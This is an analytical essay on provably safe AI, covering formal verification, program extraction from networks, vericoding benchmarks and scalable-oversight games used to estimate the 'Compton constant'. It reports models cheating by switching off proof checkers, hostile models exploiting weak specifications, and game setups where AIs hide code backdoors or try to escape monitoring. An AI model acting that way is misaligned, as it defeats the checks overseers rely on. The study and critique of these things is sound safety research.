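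The proof depends mainly on the assumption that k ≥ 0.2. A patient with failing kidneys might clear only a twentieth of the drug each hour. At 20 mg an hour, starting from zero, the amount in that patient's body passes the limit in the sixth hour and rises towards 400 mg. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply to this patient. It also assumes a starting amount, which is wrong if another ward has already given the drug.

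*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has a simple rule for turning such doubts into a number. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe within the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose that, whatever happened earlier, the chance of the patient clearing too little in a given hour is at most 1 in 10,000. Over a week of 168 hours,

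(1 − 0.0001)¹⁶⁸ ≈ 0.983,

so the risk could be as high as 1.7 per cent. A weekly limit of 1 in 100,000 would need an ε of about 6 in 100 million. Kidney failure doesn't fit the hourly rule well, because it lasts all week. If one patient in 200 has it and nobody screens for it, the bound can't be better than 1 in 200, and no further work on the proof will improve it. The hospital needs a blood test.

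### Specifying harm

The pump's specification is also incomplete. An AI that gives no drug satisfies it, even though the patient may die. Engineers can fix this by adding a minimum dose, because the lower and upper limits can both be expressed as numbers.

Harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to define. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what they do next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could forbid advice that the chatbot itself "believes" is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. They could also use a measurable proxy for harm, such as user complaints, but proxies tend to track harm only until a capable system starts optimising for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

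*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* raises these difficulties and offers several replies. Designers can require more than safety needs, as the pump's cap does. They can also specify the behavior of the whole system instead of its parts. For example, "the car hits nothing" is a statement about positions, so it doesn't require a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, which nobody can give. AI could search for cases where two draft specifications conflict, so that people can choose between them. The paper also points out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because developers who train a model on a rough objective can observe the result and correct it, whereas a certificate that a system meets a rough specification discourages people from checking.

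*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) set out 14 projects to advance the agenda, and several sceptics replied in the comments. One was Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic at the time and had turned down an offer to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper. Hatfield-Dodds supports the research but doesn't believe it can guarantee safety. As an exercise, Hatfield-Dodds asked readers to specify safety for a biology laboratory without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on genes that spread themselves through wild populations.

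Another sceptic in the same thread had worked on provable security in cryptography, where, even after decades of practice, researchers often prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof, or their definition of "secure", was wrong. Omohundro proposed starting with more tractable problems, such as building voting and banking systems that can withstand AI-driven attacks. The sceptic replied that this would do nothing about AI-designed bioweapons and so was no alternative to pausing AI. Omohundro said that it was only a first stage, but that the later stages depended on it.

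DNA synthesis is a good test of what a modest specification can guarantee. One of the framework's examples is an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set bound. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that modelling biology this well would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". AI has sped up parts of biology since then, but designing one molecule that works is much easier than being right about every molecule that might do harm. A provable contract could enforce the simpler rule that a synthesis machine makes only sequences an approving authority has signed. That would stop someone who has the smallpox genome but no signature. A committee would still have to judge each new sequence without help from the proof.

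### Incomplete world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives three answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, as with the ε in the pump example. The second is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is an advantage for a regulator. The third is that an AI able to carry out a complicated takeover plan must live in a world predictable enough to model. But an attacker only has to understand the world along one path that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every path.

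Designers can cover paths they don't understand by making pessimistic assumptions. The model allows a range of human behaviour rather than predicting what a person will do, and the verifier requires safety across the whole range. But the range can become so wide that nothing passes, as happens if the model assumes a reader might do anything after seeing an answer.

In the 2024 thread, Omohundro gave the small example of the function x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a simple method that tracks only the range of each term gives a range of −1 to 1, because it doesn't account for both terms being the same x. Another commenter said that in a real language model these ranges grow until the bound is useless. Better methods track how the terms are related, but the commenter expected the computation they require to grow sharply.

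Omohundro accepted that bounding the behaviour of a large network may not be fruitful. He proposed that the AI should instead have to submit a small program or control policy, with a proof that it is safe, before taking any action in a dangerous setting. The commenter thought this would make such systems "cripplingly uncompetitive", which is probably the central disagreement. The pump's guard works because it only has to check one number an hour, while an AI research assistant produces pages of argument that people read and act on.

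The same dispute came up again in 2025, when Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework, defended it in her post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She presented it as a way to use AI systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology. In the comments, a critic asked how anyone would build a pessimistic but still useful model of human psychology. If the plan was to limit such systems to tasks with formally checkable answers, the critic wanted an estimate of how much valuable work that would leave. In another exchange, a commenter called it "risible" to expect useful models of this kind, and someone replied that the software-security part of the plan is worth saving.

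### What happens outside the proof

Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in its landing computer. This could rule out certain bugs, but not physical failures such as a torn parachute.

Even the computer can violate a proof's assumptions. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells over and over until bits flip in the neighbouring row. Software with a valid proof then runs on memory that no longer holds what the software stored there. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to cover the hardware and its physics. Omohundro also says that any security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers, and that for the most critical infrastructure this class should include anything that obeys the laws of physics.

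Some of the people most worried about AI think trying to prove it safe is hopeless. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* with "No". It argues that a proof of good behaviour is probably impossible "even in principle", because people may be wrong about how the real world works.

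*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), by the editor of a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, takes a middle position. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but it leaves a gap between the specification and the world. The editor therefore treats verified software as one imperfect layer of defence among several, useful for protecting power grids and restricting what an AI can do. The editor calls proving a neural network itself correct a "nonstarter". Omohundro told the editor that he would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world.

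One of Goldhaber and Omohundro's 14 projects is a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would try or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber accepted, with a deadline of the end of 2026 and a condition that someone make at least three matching locks. Goldhaber later put the chance of success below 10 per cent because no relevant physical project had started. The lack of a project is better evidence of low interest than of impossibility. A lock is about as simple as a physical device with an adversary gets, but one commenter noted that much of the work would be defining "pick".

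### Which tier 3 properties could a developer prove?

Cybersecurity is the most promising item on FLI's list. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, and the proof is about software, where formal methods work best. The proof would not cover an AI persuading an employee to hand over a password, because the password is valid.

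Some properties of a kill switch can be proved. Engineers can specify a chip that halts when it receives a signed command, or one that stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. Proving that the switch can't be removed is harder, because it requires a model of every physical attack on the chip. A switch also stops only the hardware it is attached to, so an AI that has copied itself to a machine without one keeps running there even if the proof is correct.

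Robustness to misuse has clear specifications only for narrow devices, such as the synthesis machine that requires a signature. There is no agreed specification for a general assistant, because the same paragraph of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner.

Controllability is the property FLI cares about most, but it is the furthest from having a specification. One candidate in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a game in which the AI and a person share a goal that only the person knows, so the AI does best by listening to feedback. A developer could prove things about an AI's behaviour in that game, but the proof would depend on a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. The paper acknowledges that methods for learning human preferences are very sensitive to the assumptions in such models. Omohundro agrees that effective verification techniques exist for software, operating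 systems and chips, but that the AI and social levels are more challenging.

A developer applying for tier 3 approval with the proofs most likely to exist would therefore be certifying the computers around its AI. Before the developer could also certify the AI's own behavior, the regulator would have to accept a definition of control.

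## Has MIT research on interpretability and program synthesis made AI easier to verify?

Tegmark's group at MIT has worked on a plan to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, prove the code correct, and then run it in place of the network. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which works with Tegmark on the plan, describes the aim in a job notice as deploying "not untrusted neural networks, but AI-written verified code".

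Tegmark and Omohundro expected progress in two fields to make this feasible soon. AI for formal verification has since improved greatly. The group has used *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs, to get usable programs, but so far only from very small networks.

### From a network to a program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that works in four steps and automates everything except the proof. Tegmark is the paper's senior author, and Jaan Tallinn helped fund it.

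It first trains a recurrent neural network, which reads a list one item at a time and keeps a few numbers, the hidden state h, as its memory. At each step the network computes

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where x is the input, y is the output, and f and g are small networks. MIPS looks for the smallest network that gets every answer right on a batch of 65,536 test examples, because a smaller network leaves less to explain.

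The second step is simplification. Trained weights usually look random, partly because many different sets of weights compute the same function. MIPS transforms the network into a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. This can make the final program much simpler. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, the program from an unsimplified network uses constants such as 480 and −187, while the program from a simplified network just stores the five numbers and adds them.

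Next, MIPS tries to describe the network as a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of internal states and a fixed table for moving between them. Hidden states often fall into tight clusters or onto a regular grid. If they take the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can replace the values with the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network's behaviour then fits in a lookup table. Finally, MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and inserts the formula into a Python template.

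Binary addition shows the whole process. The network receives two ten-digit binary numbers, units first, and the smallest one that learned the task needed only two numbers of memory. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of its hidden states, they found four clusters, enough to encode two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. For input digits s and t, that program computes

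digit = carry XOR s XOR t

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, otherwise 0

where XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, it reads 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first pair gives 0 and carries 1, the second pair does the same, and the third gives 1. The output is 0, 0, 1, which is 4 with the units first. This is the method children learn at school, and the network had found it from examples alone.

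Michaud and colleagues then translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language designed for verification, and proved that it matches Dafny's own ten-bit addition on every input. There are only about a million pairs of ten-bit inputs, so a laptop could have tested them all. Ten bits leave no room for a final carry, so under the specification the correct output for 1023 + 1 is 0.

The proof covers the program but not the network. Both answered the test examples correctly, which is evidence that they agree but not proof, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the program instead.

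### How often extraction worked

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, missed. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, including 11 that MIPS missed. The comparison was lopsided because GPT-4 Turbo had to infer each rule from a single input list and its matching output, with three tries, whereas the networks trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. Michaud and colleagues say their benchmark could never show MIPS outperforming a language model, and they present the two methods as complementary.

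The 32 successes matter more as a measure of how often MIPS can extract a program from a trained network. Michaud and colleagues kept only the tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, and extraction still failed on about half of them. Some of the failures were on tasks closely related to the successes. For example, MIPS could extract addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

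Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons. Some networks were slightly noisy, which put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no simple formula fit it. Others were not finite-state machines. For instance, a network could track the most frequent digit in a list by storing a continuously varying quantity, which MIPS could not represent.

### Vericoding

The network was unnecessary for binary addition. People already know what addition is, so they can write the specification and ask a language model for a program that meets it. In *vericoding*, the model also writes a machine-checkable proof that the program meets the specification. The name contrasts with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal description without any proof that the code is correct.

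*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications in three languages: Dafny, Verus (a verification tool for the Rust programming language) and Lean. Dafny and Verus use automated solvers to fill in much of a proof. Lean, which mathematicians also use, requires more of the proof to be written out explicitly.

Each task is a file with gaps where the code and proof belong. A model fills the gaps, a script looks for cheating, and the proof checker runs. If the answer fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all. The script is necessary because models tried to cheat, for example by inserting a command that switches off the checker.

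| Language | Specifications in the benchmark | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The success rates leave out tasks that failed quality checks, and the Lean rates also leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. Tegmark quotes the last column in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. That column is a reasonable measure of what AI could do in 2025, since a developer can run nine models and use the checker to find a valid answer. The rise from 68 to 96 per cent on the easier task, proving an existing program correct, is harder to interpret because it compares one model in 2024 with the combined successes of several in 2025. The best single model in 2025 reached 89 per cent.

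The benchmark's version of binary addition requires an output that contains only 0s and 1s and represents the sum of the two inputs. This specification is better than the one for MIPS because it covers numbers of any length and does not allow the program to lose a carry. The task is one of 62 on large numbers, which were hard in 2025. At least one model solved 48 per cent of them in Dafny, 13 per cent in Lean and 5 per cent in Verus.

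Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of successful answers by hand. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the computer had checked a valid proof that the program met a flawed specification. Models satisfied the weak specifications with trivial programs.

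Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at the Beneficial AI Foundation, and the other five, including Tegmark, were at MIT. The foundation and Tegmark's group are also building open-source verification tools, including a framework for collaborative verification. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* mentions a more recent foundation project, Signal Shot, and argues for formal methods as a defence against AI-driven hacking.

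### Newer scores

The models in that benchmark are more than a year old, and later results are hard to compare with theirs. In 2025, at least one of the nine models solved 8 per cent of the problems from CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks. By May 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could write an arguably valid specification for 98.8 per cent of CLEVER's problems, and CLEVER's own stricter scoring accepted 81.3 per cent, according to the research aggregator ScienceToStartup. The 2026 figures are for writing the specification, whereas the 8 per cent is for writing the code and the proof.

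The progress on specifications is welcome, but it complicates the plan, in which people are supposed to control what the theorem states. If an AI also writes the specification, someone still has to read it and notice what is missing.

Most benchmark tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, while real programs are far longer and have parts that depend on one another. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, therefore pairs the vericoding benchmark with Dalek Bench, which tests whether a model can complete or repair Lean proofs in an existing codebase. Theodore Ehrenborg, a co-author of the vericoding benchmark, gave a seminar on the same difficulty in March 2026. According to the announcement by Lummis (2026), *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, AI's most impressive proofs had been of mathematical theorems, and the techniques used for them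 do not transfer directly to software.

### Proofs about software that people use

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream by making it cheap. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs took a few weeks, whereas experts had spent 20 person-years verifying the seL4 kernel.

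Much of the speed came from a clever choice of specification. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that *fuzzes* open-source software, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Unlike in ten-digit addition, no amount of testing could establish this, because a 64 MB file can take more than 2 to the power of 500 million forms and testing can only sample them.

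The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The small core of the proof checker Rocq verified every step. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for them. If a library needed a fix, the theorem holds only for the repaired version, so users who haven't updated are not covered.

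EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the other limits. The theorems cover only the parts of each library that the tests reach. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on mathematical models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model, but that gap is narrowing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that researchers at two security companies produced with AI and expert guidance. The proof covers the whole execution of an x86 Linux program.

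A more basic limit is that software can do the wrong thing without crashing. A login function that accepts every password would satisfy a theorem that it never crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, which break unwritten rules for how software should behave and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

"Doesn't crash" is a convenient specification because it is the same for every program. To prove that software does its job, someone has to specify the job. Claude managed this for zlib, the data-compression code in the Linux kernel, where a published internet standard, RFC 1950, already defined the correct behaviour, but most software has no such document.

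The same limit appeared in 2026, when the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny asked Claude to formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run does not show that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the model of the system. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the rate of flawed specifications in the vericoding benchmark supports their argument.

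### Does extraction work on a language model?

The largest hidden state in the MIPS experiments had 81 numbers. Michaud and colleagues called their work "a modest first attempt" and left transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, for future work.

Parts of the method scale very badly. To label clusters that encode b bits, MIPS tries every possible assignment, and there are (2ᵇ)! of them. Two bits give 24 assignments, three give 40,320, and four give about 21 trillion. Better algorithms could avoid this search. Networks also often compute with continuous quantities instead of moving between a few distinct states, and it is harder to see how better algorithms would solve that problem.

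Michaud and colleagues offer one reason for hope. MIPS's simplification step works best on recurrent networks that update their memory by a linear rule. Some large language models are built this way, and researchers have found that they can perform as well as transformers. But a simpler update rule would not remove the billions of other weights, which store most of what the model learned in training.

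Researchers with far more experience of large models have given up on a similar goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how the company's interpretability team moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the preceding year. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures its progress on practical test tasks. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, gave the example of Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

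Nanda had been blunter in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He did not see a realistic way for interpretability to provide the robust guarantees that some people want from it, though he still thinks the field is useful for safety. Wiblin suggests in his summary of the interview that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help, alongside other techniques. That might be enough for a monitor that flags suspicious behaviour, but not for a proof.

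This is one team's judgement. In a reply called *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critic argues that the new approach selects for whatever improves a score, not for understanding. If the critic is right, progress on extraction may be slow partly because researchers have stopped working on it.

AI might also make it easier to extract programs from language models, as it has made it easier to write proofs, but the results would be harder to check. A proof checker can definitively accept or reject each attempt at a proof. Usually the only practical way to test whether a program captures what a language model has learned is to compare their answers on examples, which is the kind of evidence the plan was meant to replace. Even a perfect translation of a medical chatbot into a program would be easier to inspect than the chatbot but no easier to prove safe, because good medical advice, unlike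 addition, has no specification to check the program against.

### Proofs about an AI's code and proofs about the AI

Claude's 180 million lines of proof are about software and do not cover Claude itself. The Rocq proof checker would have accepted the same lines from a hostile model, so a verified program is no evidence that the model that wrote the proof is safe.

A hostile model can still exploit anything the specification leaves open. If the specification requires only that an encryption library not crash, the model could write one that uses a predictable key and still prove that it meets the specification. Vericoding therefore protects strongly against an untrusted AI where the specification is complete, as it nearly is for addition or data compression, and much more weakly elsewhere.

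An agent such as GPT-6 Astra raises a further problem, because it decides what to do as well as writing code. Even if every program it can use were proven correct, the agent could still misuse one. For example, it could send a fraudulent invoice through an email program proven to send exactly the message it receives to the right address.

For a tier 3 application, the 2026 results would help most with the software that confines an agent, such as the code that checks its permissions or carries out a stop command. Proofs of that software used to be so expensive that a regulator could hardly require them, but now it probably could. For precisely defined jobs, such as calculating a payroll, developers could also have the AI write a verified program and then run only that program. They can't do that with a general assistant, because people want it for tasks that nobody has specified in advance.

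## What is the Compton constant, and how is it estimated?

The *Compton constant* is Tegmark's name for the probability that humans lose control of a very advanced AI. Nobody can derive this number by proof, because nobody has a definition of control that a computer could check. Instead, Tegmark and three of his students at MIT had language models play games in which one model tries to get past another's supervision, and used the results to predict how well supervision would work on stronger systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments and names the constant after Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory.

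### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if the energy released set off further fusions, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult Compton. They met at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that they needed further experiments to rule out the danger, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*.

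Compton's condition, as Scroll.in quotes it, did not include a number. The project could go on only if the scientists reached "a firm and reliable conclusion" that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere or the oceans.

In a 1959 article in The American Weekly, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had told her he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". She added that "calculation proved the figures slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage.

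Buck's article, the original source, gives the figure as three in a million, but later writers have changed it in both directions. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. Its sentence is almost identical to a note that the science journalist John Horgan attached to an interview with the physicist Hans Bethe in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, so the error may have started there. Engels and colleagues give 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times Buck's figure, though they call the story "apocryphal".

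There is good reason to doubt that anyone calculated a probability. The best-known analysis is a Los Alamos report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Trinity. They compared how fast fusion would produce energy in hot air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. They called the ratio of loss to production the "safety factor" and found that it always stays above 1, which means the reaction would die out.

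The safety factor got fairly close to 1. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, puts its lowest value at about 1.6 in a comment in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. It fell that low only at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb the physicists were considering could make the air.

To turn the safety factor of 1.6 into a probability, the physicists would have had to estimate the chance that their calculation was wrong by more than that margin, and they didn't. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found "nothing resembling a catastrophe risk estimate" in the 1946 analysis, nor any result from which to derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe, through an intermediary, where Compton's figure came from. Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought that Compton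 had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high. Bethe had told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

Bethe also insisted that ignition was "simply impossible", and physicists now agree. But Wiescher and Langanke point out that in 1945 nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists could not strictly rule ignition out. Researchers at Oak Ridge took those measurements in the 1950s and found that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe, tired of the subject, played down the doubts that remained at the time of Trinity. Teller had another group redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen-bomb test.

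Compton probably did give Buck the three-in-a-million figure, since he never corrected it in the three years before his death. But it makes more sense as a limit on acceptable risk than as a calculated probability. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes it as the only documented attempt to set such a limit for Trinity. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

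### Oversight as a game

*Scalable oversight* means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Developers hope it will let people control systems that are too capable for people to check directly. Engels and colleagues model it as a game between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an attacker, which they call Houdini. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is G and the attacker's is H, then

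P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Suppose the overseer has a rating of 1,000 and the attacker 1,200. The exponent is 200/400, or 0.5, and 10 to the power of 0.5 is about 3.16. The overseer therefore wins 1/(1 + 3.16) of the games, or 24 per cent. If the attacker's lead grows to 400 points, the overseer wins one game in eleven.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game. To measure general capability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They assume that skill at a game depends on general capability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model can't play properly, and small improvements in general capability make no difference. Above the minimum, skill rises linearly with general capability. Once the model has mastered the game, further increases add nothing.

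They tested this pattern on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who gets to 16 can always win, because the opponent has to move to a number from 17 to 20, and 21 is then within reach. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the three stages fairly well. Programs by weak models all played poorly, those by stronger models improved steadily, and the best levelled off once they had found the winning strategy.

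Engels and colleagues then used four games that are closer to oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the overseers) talk and vote to expel a secret killer (the attacker), who eliminates one of them each night.
- In Debate, two attackers argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer has to pick the correct one.
- In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a malicious flaw in a program that still passes its normal tests, and the overseer inspects the program for hidden behaviour.
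- In Wargames, the attacker plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the overseer plays the company's monitoring system, and a third model narrates five months of events and decides whether the AI got out.

### Nested oversight

An overseer that is far behind an attacker may do better with help from models in between. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model supervises one slightly stronger than itself. If that works, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises the next one, and so on up to the most capable system. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product

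P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Adding a step makes each game easier for the overseer but adds another game it could lose. Suppose a game gives overseers a built-in advantage of 400 rating points over attackers of equal general capability, and each extra point of general capability adds one point to either player's game rating. The system to be controlled is 400 points more capable than the first trusted model. In a single step, this lead cancels the overseer's advantage, and the overseer wins with probability 0.50. With one model halfway between them, the overseer is 200 points ahead in each of two games. It wins each with probability 0.76 and both with probability 0.58. With three steps, the probability of winning every game falls to 0.56, so two steps are best.

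Without the built-in advantage, nesting lowers the chance of success. A single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and two steps succeed about 6 per cent of the time (0.24 × 0.24). Engels and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. In some games that favour the overseer, nesting raises the chance of success from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent, but when the attacker has the advantage, a single step is usually best.

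The last column below gives their estimated success rates for a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Overseer's skill as capability rises | Attacker's skill as capability rises | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than the attacker's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly constant | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
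| Wargames | Rises | Roughly constant | 9.4% |

At this gap, the overseer's higher success rate in Debate is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking answers at random.

### Where the 90 per cent comes from

In May 2025 Tegmark told the Guardian that he had done calculations like Compton's. The newspaper reported that he had found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

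Engels and colleagues make no such estimate. They mention the Compton constant only when discussing future work, where they propose testing oversight in more realistic settings. They write that the overseer's success rate in those more realistic settings would give an estimate of the risk of losing control. The 90 per cent probably comes from the failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames, which are 90.0 and 90.6 per cent. Elo's formula alone gives a similar figure, 90.9 per cent, for a 400-point lead.

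Deriving a 90 per cent chance of losing control from those games requires several more assumptions, and the estimate is sensitive to them. The table's figures for a hostile minority and for repeated chances are illustrative and start from the Wargames result.

| Assumption | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Wargames represents real oversight | 91% |
| Mafia does | 86% |
| Debate does | 48% |
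| All four games count equally | 79% |
| Only one in five such systems would try to escape | 18% |
| The overseer gets ten independent chances to catch the AI, and one is enough | 37% |
| The AI gets ten independent chances to escape, and one is enough | Almost 100% |

The size of the gap matters just as much. With Elo's formula alone, the failure rate is 50 per cent if the attacker has no lead, 76 per cent for a lead of 200 points and 99 per cent for 800. Four hundred points is a convenient place to read the curves, not a forecast of how far the first superintelligence will be ahead of its overseers. The gap could be smaller if a developer advanced in smaller steps and checked each model before building the next, while a sudden jump in capability would widen it.

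The one-in-five row concerns motive. In the experiments, the attacker always tries to win because it is prompted to. The 90 per cent is therefore, at best, the chance that oversight fails *if* the AI is trying to defeat it. The overall chance of losing control this way is that figure multiplied by the probability that the AI is hostile, and the games provide no evidence about that probability. A safety engineer designing a safeguard might reasonably assume the worst and set it at 1, but the result would not be a prediction of how likely loss of control is.

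### Do the games resemble real oversight?

The Wargames result is the closest in subject to loss of control but probably the weakest evidence about it. The attacker only lists things an escaping AI might do and never has to carry them out. The narrator, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, turns the two sides' plans into a story, so an overseer's loss reflects how a language model tends to tell such stories. A scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, whom the AI tries to manipulate, appears in 12 per cent of the transcripts. Engels and colleagues think the name comes from a character on a chatbot site.

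The gap probably explains little of the Wargames figure, either. The attackers' ratings hardly changed with their general capability, so a model 400 points ahead of the overseer should do about as well as one at the overseer's level. The overseer seems to lose most of these games whichever model it plays. That might reflect a real weakness in monitoring, or it might come from the game's rules and narrator. Engels and colleagues tried telling the narrator to be strict and limiting each side to five actions per turn, but the results barely changed.

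Backdoor Code is a better test because it involves real programs and a task that developers already give to AI. But its 90 per cent failure rate is an extrapolation, made by extending the fitted lines to more capable attackers. In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers.

That extension is questionable. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but they were no better at hiding a working backdoor from the overseer. Once a model can write a working backdoor nearly every time, it can't improve further in this way, so the attacker's line should flatten. The three-stage model allows for a plateau like the one in the counting game, but Engels and colleagues assumed no plateau when they calculated the success rates.

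The risk could also be higher than the 90 per cent estimate. The backdoors in the test were often obvious to a human reader, whereas a real attacker could spread one across several files or hide it in how one piece of software calls another. A much more capable AI might also find a kind of attack that none of the tested models used, which researchers can't predict from a curve fitted to weaker models. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk.

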